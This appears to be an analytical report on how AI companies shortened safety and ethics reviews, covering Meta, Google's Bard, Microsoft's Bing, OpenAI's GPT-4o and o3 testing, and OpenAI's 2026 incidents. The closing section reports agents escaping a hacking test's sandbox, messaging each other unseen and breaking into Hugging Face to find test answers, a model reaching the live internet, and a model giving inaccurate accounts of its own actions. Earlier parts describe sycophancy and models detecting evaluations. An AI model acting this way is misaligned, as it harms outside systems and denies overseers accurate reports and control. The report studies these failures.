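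Executives override ethical objections more readily than legal ones, although both delay launches, so delay is not the only reason ethics review is vulnerable. Ignoring a lawyer can lead to a fine or a lawsuit that the company itself pays for, while much of the harm an ethics reviewer warns about falls on other people.

Some ethics staff accept that product managers should make the final decision. The applied scientist from the three-month project found the compromises frustrating but agreed with this arrangement, because a model also has to be useful and affordable to run.

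Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for similar patterns at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The paper names five ways in which formal oversight can lose its influence:

- Reviewers can advise but have no power to change a decision.
- Shorter schedules leave time for the procedure but little for discussion.
- Leaders put speed and technical progress first.
- So many departments share responsibility that it is unclear who is accountable.
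- Public commitments to ethics carry little authority inside the company.

The first three mechanisms closely match what the interviewees described. But Frimpong worked alone, used only public documents, and set out all five mechanisms before turning to the companies. He also chose companies that had both strong competition and known controversies, with no company under less pressure for comparison, so the paper can't show that competition weakened the oversight. Microsoft is the least convincing case, because Frimpong found less visible conflict there and relied mainly on the company's exposure to the same pressures. The mechanisms are most useful as a list of things to look for.

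### When review is only a ritual

Product teams are sometimes right that a review wastes their time. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) that some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms just to start a review.

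A review that never changes a product delays it without improving it. The questions may be pointless, or the reviewers may find real problems that nobody acts on. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. A company that sees only that its reviews change nothing could abolish them as useless, even though they changed nothing because it ignored their findings.

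The company can usually tell from its own records whether the problem is the review process or the people who dismiss reviewers' concerns. If reviewers raised few concerns in a year and none came true, the forms are probably too long or cover the wrong things. If reviewers raised concerns that later turned up as complaints or incidents, whoever dismissed those concerns is at fault.

### Meta's case for automating most reviews

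A new font in a messaging app needs less scrutiny than a chatbot for teenagers. A company that examines both equally will spend too long on the font and probably too little time on the chatbot. Meta used this argument in 2025 to change how it reviews nearly everything it launches.

According to current and former employees, Meta has had to review products for privacy under a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Meta (2025) said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. About a month later, Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* that executives thought the reviews had slowed launches. Privacy teams would have less authority to delay products, and product teams would get the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable. Meta would also reassess past decisions made on privacy grounds, according to Social Media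 Today.

In May, NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, an update could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks them to.

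Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that experts would still handle novel and complex ones. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". People write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person. This is compatible with most of what NPR reported, because in many cases no person will look at the particular product before it launches.

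The potential benefit of automating reviews is large. Protti says that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If the number were 20,000 and software handled 90% of them, reviewers working the same hours could spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 2,000. Software can also check a product while engineers are still writing the code, which would solve much of the problem of late review.

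Reviewers gain the time that automation saves only if they keep their jobs. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk team in October 2025. Protti told staff in a memo that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes Meta telling employees that it no longer needed as many roles. Meta therefore used at least some of the time saved to reduce staff rather than to examine risky products more closely.

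The argument also depends on knowing which products are low-risk before anyone has examined them. At Meta, that judgement starts with answers from the team that wants to launch, and the company evaluates such teams partly on how quickly they launch. If the questionnaire wrongly cleared one in 200 of the 18,000 automated cases, 90 risky products or updates would reach users each year without human review, and a few might pose serious risks. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Mistakes in those areas can do harm that a later update won't repair, though some of the decisions are surely minor.

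Meta says it audits the automated decisions for projects that no person assessed. That is the right check, and its results would do much to settle the dispute. Protti said in March 2026 that AI usually makes the first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy, but didn't say how many risks the software misses or how many human reviewers used to miss. Without both figures, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the new system is better or worse.

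The amount of review a product got depended on the law as well as on risk. An internal announcement said that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, and NPR suggested that EU rules might partly shield users there from the changes. The same feature is no safer for users in the United States. As with the lawyers in the interview study, people kept their influence over products where the law gave the company a reason to let them.

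### Releasing a product to find its faults

Developers also argue that some faults appear only when the public uses a product. Iterative deployment means releasing early, watching what goes wrong and fixing it in later versions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab."

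Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that harms one user in 100,000. If 1,000 people test it, they have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, the company needs about 300,000 users, far more than any laboratory can recruit. Real use may also reveal behaviour that tests miss, because models can now often detect when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra seemed to in many of its evaluations. Some of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed agreed that companies needed to see how people used a product and could be too cautious beforehand.

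By the same arithmetic, the fault will on average have harmed three people by the time 300,000 have used the chatbot. If it gave them the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, an apology and an update are enough, but if it revealed their medical records or encouraged them to hurt themselves, the update protects only later users. Iterative deployment works well when the harm is small and reversible. It can't justify releasing a product whose likely faults would kill someone or give out instructions for a weapon, because the company would find the fault only after it had done the harm.

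A company can withdraw a chatbot within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, but once it lets people download the model, as Meta did with its Llama models, it can't retrieve their copies.

The company also has to notice the harm. People complain about a wrong answer because they can see it. A hiring tool that ranks some applicants lower because of their background may draw hardly any complaints, since no applicant sees how it scored the others. The tool could score millions of people without the company noticing the bias, unless it had decided in advance what to measure.

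Participants at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some generative AI problems that dominated the news after a launch were already known inside the company. The teams had not made fixing them a priority. The companies did not need a release to find these problems, though the public's reaction may have shown them how much the problems mattered.

Later fixes also have to compete for time. Several ethics staff had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over successive releases instead of demanding them all before the first. That can be sensible when the remaining faults are minor. But the next release has its own deadline and new features, and the team is under the same pressure to postpone the fixes again.

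The NYU centre recommended instead that companies keep new products in the laboratory until they were fully tested and safe. Taken literally, that would stop nearly every release, since testers can always find something more. A staged release is a compromise, but it reduces how much the company learns as well as the harm. With a first group of 10,000 users, the chatbot's fault would probably harm nobody, and the company would have only about a one in ten chance of discovering it.

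## Launches with shortened reviews, 2023 to 2025

Outsiders seldom learn how a company reviewed a product, because most of the people who know have signed confidentiality agreements. Between 2023 and 2025, some of them talked to reporters or passed on documents, revealing parts of the reviews behind several well-known releases by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The evidence that reviews were shortened varies in quality. A company's own admission is the most reliable, because a company has little reason to invent a failure, although it chooses how much to admit. Documents and recordings preserve what people wrote or said at the time, but reporters may have received only a selection. Readers can check whether a named witness was in a position to know, but for an anonymous source they have to trust the reporter.

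### Google's Bard

Google could have released a public chatbot before OpenAI did. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. When ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, some Google engineers blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for its slowness.

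At Google, a group called Responsible Innovation, led by Jen Gennai, checked projects against the company's AI principles, and Google scored products on their readiness for release in categories such as child safety and fairness. But ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, according to two employees cited in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg report. The report drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, therefore had no fixed set of checks to pass, so it is hard to say exactly how much review Google skipped.

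Google changed its standards in the months before the launch. A company presentation described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed fairness and ethics reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. According to the same presentation, Khaleej Times reported, Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. In December 2022 Gennai told her group that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%. The required score for child safety stayed at 100%. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told senior research and safety executives to speed up AI projects, according to a recording of Gennai describing the meeting.

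Google then asked its employees to try Bard. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In a risk evaluation submitted in March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

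Gennai gave a different account. She said that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. According to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, she also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview product and that demos did not normally go through these review steps.

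She may well be right about the procedure. Calling a product an "experiment" justifies a lighter review only if few people use it and they know not to rely on it. The limited release and the disclaimers helped meet those conditions, but bad diving advice is just as dangerous in a preview. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also chose the word because the public might forgive an experiment's faults.

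Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in an antitrust trial that the company had not rushed Bard out because of Microsoft's plans. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* compares her testimony with the timeline. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, less than a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, and had no product to show. In a public demonstration, Bard got a question about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value. Investors may have been reacting to Google's competitive position as much as to the mistake. Google's leaders knew how costly a visible error could be when they approved the launch the next month.

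There is good evidence that reviewers advised against the launch and that Gennai changed their document, since she acknowledges making corrections. The claim that she hid serious dangers is less certain because it rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders would need both versions of the document to settle it.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them, and had used them for GPT-4. The board was supposed to examine a model before its first release and before anyone built it into another product.

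In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly alleged that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that review (Roose, New York Times, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

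Kokotajlo was a named source, but he was repeating what others had told him. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald published the story with that denial. After publication, Microsoft looked again, and Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

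This is among the firmest evidence in these cases because Microsoft confirmed a fact it had just denied. The evidence also took more than a year to become public. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose its test of the chatbot in India or what it had learned there.

The Indian users had apparently found the fault that later embarrassed Microsoft. On November 23, 2022, one of them reported on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm the replies were authentic but found them similar to those Roose and others received in February 2023, after the new Bing launched. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch that the chatbot might give inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing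 Chat’s unhinged responses*. A small early release is useful only if someone reads the complaints and can delay the wider launch.

Microsoft's ethics staff had already raised broader objections in 2022, when they wrote in several documents that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some employees thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a program that sometimes got its facts wrong. Microsoft replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Like Google, it limited the first release. But Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in a March 2023 email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things that could be fixed later.

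### The end of Microsoft's ethics and society team

While it prepared Bing, Microsoft was shrinking the team that helped designers apply its AI principles to products. The ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to roughly seven in October 2022 and told the remaining members on March 6, 2023, that it was eliminating the team, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

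Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same". He said that the team was evolving rather than going away and that product teams would do more of the work themselves, but the team no longer existed five months later.

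Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. Seven salaries are a trivial saving by comparison. The final cut was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company, so saving money may still have been the immediate reason for it, but the recording links the larger cut in October to the pressure for speed.

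Microsoft responded that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and that its overall spending on this work was rising. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Former members of the team said product designers often did not know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job had been to explain how.

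In one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that users could produce near-copies of an artist's work by typing the artist's name, and it proposed blocking the names of living artists, among other measures. Employees say that Microsoft adopted neither of the two main proposals before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says that it changed the tool in response to the memo, which is compatible with the employees' account.

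The recording and Microsoft's own statements confirm the cuts, but their effect on Bing is much less clear. The chatbot was already public when Microsoft dismissed the last seven members, so only the October cut could have weakened the review before launch. The members who remained after October attended daily meetings with the Bing team, and after the launch they recorded concerns that users might become too dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a person.

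### GPT-4o's week of tests

In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it set up a preparedness team to look for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply its new testing protocol. If the risks seemed high enough, the protocol called for human evaluators with advanced training in biology and for outside auditors.

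The team completed the tests in one week. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three people, that staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

The party invitation is weak evidence about the tests themselves, since many companies plan a celebration before they finish a product, and the employees who complained also expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that the leaders had treated the result as settled. The article also quotes two named critics. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, so he could not have watched that week's tests.

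OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had run extensive tests, held back some audio and visual features for further work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking on condition of anonymity, said that one week had been enough to finish the tests but that the timing was "squeezed", and that his team was rethinking its whole approach.

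His account describes how the team prepared for a schedule it couldn't change. In the weeks before the final model arrived, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to read the results. In April the team and OpenAI's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

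The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI keep its date even if the new version failed, so the testers could report bad news without cancelling the launch. The same arrangement could also give testers more time. In the worked example, waiting three weeks cost the company $210 million because it had only its older models to sell. Suppose it could instead sell a tested version of the new model that earned $8.5 million of the extra $10 million a day and added no risk of its own. Waiting would then cost $31.5 million in lost earnings and $5 million for the tests. That is less than the $40 million in expected losses the company would avoid, so it would choose to wait out of self-interest.

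A fallback still depends on someone spotting the problem before the launch. Rehearsals can shorten the tests but don't reduce the time reviewers need to understand results nobody has seen before. OpenAI had warned its advisers that the time for this would be brief.

Both sides agree that the tests took one week and the schedule was tight. The accounts of the staff complaints, the party and the fallback all come from people the Washington Post did not name, although one of them was speaking for the team that ran the tests.

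### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model agreed with users and praised them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the update came to be released.

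OpenAI normally reviewed such updates in four ways. Automated tests measured general usefulness and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked with the model to see how it behaved, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Finally, an A/B test gave a small share of users the new version and compared their responses with those of users on the existing version.

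The update went through all of these steps, so OpenAI had not shortened the review in the ordinary sense. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' vague unease.

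The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery. The update added a new reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattery because people tend to like being praised. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The A/B test also used these ratings as one of its measures, so it was partly measuring something close to what the training had just rewarded.

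OpenAI called its decision "the wrong call". By Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The public release revealed a fault that the internal review had missed, and OpenAI reversed the update quickly. The harm was probably small for most people, but restoring the old version could not undo the harm to any user in a mental health crisis who had acted on an impulse with the model's encouragement.

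OpenAI also disclosed that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that researchers were studying emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test that updates had to pass. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression.

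Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats these admissions as signs that OpenAI released the update too soon. It also collects public remarks by staff, including Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the ratings. "Too soon" is fair if it means before anyone had followed up the testers' doubts, but another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

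Companies rarely make admissions this specific, and there is little reason to doubt this one. It omits how many testers felt uneasy and how strongly they said so, details that would help outsiders judge how bad the decision was at the time.

### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

A few days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety tests. According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary, eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had received "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people.

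For comparison, the sources pointed to GPT-4, which testers had for six months before its release in March 2023. According to Windows Central, one person familiar with those tests said that dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in, so a tester who stopped after a week would have missed them.

GPT-4's release in March 2023 was less careful than its six months of testing suggest, because some of the public was using early versions while the testers were still at work. Microsoft was showing early GPT-4 results to some users in India before the end of 2022. According to GeekWire, Microsoft later confirmed that people using the Bing preview had been talking to an early version for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

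The testers objected to the methods as well as the number of days. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with fine-tuned versions of its models, given extra training in a subject such as biology to show what a determined expert could get out of them. This requires special data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier, included such a result only for GPT-4o. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, instead of the version it would release.

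One person testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important", and called the change reckless. Kokotajlo, the former researcher who had disclosed the Bing test, pointed out in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It added that there was no agreed standard for tests such as fine-tuning.

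The point about automation is partly valid. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and testers in 2025 could reuse much of what others had built for earlier models. But automation helps least with the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4, when people may not have known in advance what to ask.

After o3's release, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools for letting it act on its own. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

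METR made that statement under its own name and had direct knowledge of its schedule, so the short testing window is well established for at least one outside tester. The claims about OpenAI's internal tests still rely on anonymous sources, but they are more credible because they come from eight people inside and outside the company rather than one.

### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

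Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. AI safety researchers criticised both delays. Google explained its delay by saying that the first release was experimental, much as it had described Bard two years earlier.

The dates are public, but a late report is only weak evidence of a short review, because a company can finish its tests before the launch and take another month to write them up. Until the report is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has done this or is still testing a model the public already uses.

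### How strong the evidence is

| Case | What happened to the review | Best evidence | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | A manager changed reviewers' advice against launch | Her own statements; documents and a recording; anonymous sources on the details | Whether the changes hid serious risks |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | The test began without the safety board's approval | Company admission, after a named witness came forward | What the board knew when it approved the test later |
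| Microsoft's ethics team, 2022–23 | Microsoft cut it from about 30 people to seven, then to none | Company statements and a recording | How much the October cut affected Bing |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff fitted the tests into one week | Company admission of a tight schedule; anonymous sources on the pressure | What a longer test would have found |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good user ratings outweighed testers' unease | Detailed company admission | How strongly the testers objected |
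| o3, April 2025 | Testers had days instead of months | Named outside tester, for its own work; eight anonymous sources | How much automation made up for the lost time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Reports came out weeks after release | Publication dates | How long the tests lasted |

These cases are not enough to estimate how often companies shorten their reviews. People contact reporters when they are angry or worried, and a full-length review gives them nothing to report. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and the public knows a good deal about the review of one GPT-4o update because the update went wrong. A review could also stop a product, as happened with Meena, and other such cases may never have become public. A fair estimate would require the planned and actual review times for every release, which only the companies could provide.

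The cases also don't show whether more time would have prevented the harm. Google's reviewers had already found Bard's faults, and Microsoft had complaints from India months before the wider launch, so those reviewers needed the authority to delay a release. The week of tests on GPT-4o checked for catastrophic abilities and was not designed to predict harm to individual users, over which families have since sued OpenAI. Lack of time was the main complaint about the testing of o3, but the testers were warning that they might have missed problems, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have found any.

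## OpenAI in 2026: warnings, incidents and halted releases

The launches of 2023 to 2025 show that companies saved time on reviews, but not how much time they lost later as a result. OpenAI's 2026 record is more useful for estimating that lost time, because the company published dates for much of the work it stopped and restarted between July and October.

### The employees' warnings

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times published this account in late September, and DT Next reprinted it.

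The paper's reporters saw the emails containing the warnings. The article doesn't make clear whether they also saw the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees, who spoke anonymously. It also doesn't identify the tests, so the two employees may not have been warning about the ones that went wrong in July. The employees said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

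The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its report with some care. But OpenAI had confirmed a month before the report that its monitors were not running on the July tests.

### The break-in and the first pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, mainly to find answers to the test. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

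OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, security staff opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage, and the tests resumed after repairs. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

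OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI found that the version it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This comparison favours the monitors, since the company had improved them using what it learned from the incident. In September, however, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products in July would probably have prevented the break-in.

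Measuring a model's full abilities is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks its actions, but a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower test scores. OpenAI could have run the same tests with the monitors on. The computing power required might explain why it didn't, or nobody may have thought of it.

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, many other Astra jobs were also waiting for more secure environments. The large run restarted on August 28, but some smaller experiments were still on hold at the beginning of September.

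OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. At the rates in the worked example, that is about what one day of delay costs.

### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI slowed it down because, on August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for the model. The next day OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and that it had expanded its tests of the model's safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release.

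Astra came out 27 days later, on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first, so they could repair weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI has said only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks". It had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. Some of those 27 days would have gone to ordinary preparation anyway, but the two-week pause had also stopped some of Astra's training, and the 27 days may not include that loss.

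OpenAI had some results to show for the delay. In its decoy test, which used the hardest tasks from the July exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. The delay does not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects.

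The delay does not seem to have cost OpenAI much ground. On launch day the company said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

On September 20 a research model in training reached a public chatbot on the live internet, although OpenAI had designed the environment to offer only stored web pages. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model, even though the training process had correctly penalised what it did.

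The new protections had therefore failed within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. According to the New York Times, a review of past activity found other cases of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had missed.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and engineers then closed them. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described the work publicly on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

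During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* points out that this was a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its own actions.

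Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, also described a trade-off. Users dislike a lazy model, one that quits when a task becomes difficult, but a model trained to persist may go beyond its permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so by holding it back OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

The same trait had caused trouble in July. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Leaving them out would have made the test shorter and safer, but OpenAI would have been slower to notice a model that could solve one. The company is now training its models to stop and report when a task looks impossible.

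OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the next top model in mid-November. On one test of professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, so the cancellation did not stop the whole generation of models.

### The days lost

| Halt | Dates | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
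| First pause in reinforcement learning | After the July break-in | 14 | OpenAI's figure |
| Largest training run | About July 20 to August 28 | About 39 | End date from OpenAI; start date estimated |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7 to September 3 | 27 | OpenAI's dates; the true delay to the launch is unknown |
| Second training pause | September 20 to October 1 | 11 | OpenAI's figure |
| Wait for a new top model after the GPT-6.1 cancellation | October to mid-November | About 15 to 45 | Estimate, since only the planned month is public |

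These figures overlap, so adding them would count some days twice. The two training pauses total 25 days. If OpenAI stopped its largest run as soon as it understood the break-in, its most ambitious training was paused for about 50 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1.

During those weeks OpenAI still trained smaller models, sold its products and launched Astra, so it lost much less from 50 days without its largest training runs than it would have from 50 days without a product. The last row measures a different kind of delay, the wait for a successor to a model that failed its tests. The failed model was never ready, so the wait results from its fault rather than from the test that found it.

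### Whether skipping the monitors saved time

OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. The July tests ran for about 11 days, from the 8th to the 19th. If the company had no spare chips, so that all the extra computation lengthened the tests, monitoring would have extended them to about 13 days.

A far broader programme might have covered everything the models did in the 68 days from the first unauthorised message, on May 12, until July 19. On the same assumption, it would have added about 14 days. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs. Engineers would also have needed time to connect the monitors to the tests, but they could have done most of that alongside other work.

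Of the delays, OpenAI links the first pause, which lasted 14 days, most directly to the break-in. On the lower estimate, leaving the monitors off saved two days and lost 14. On the higher estimate, it saved as many days as it lost, not counting the investigation or the longer hold on the company's largest run. OpenAI now accepts the 20% anyway, so leaving the monitors off had only postponed it.

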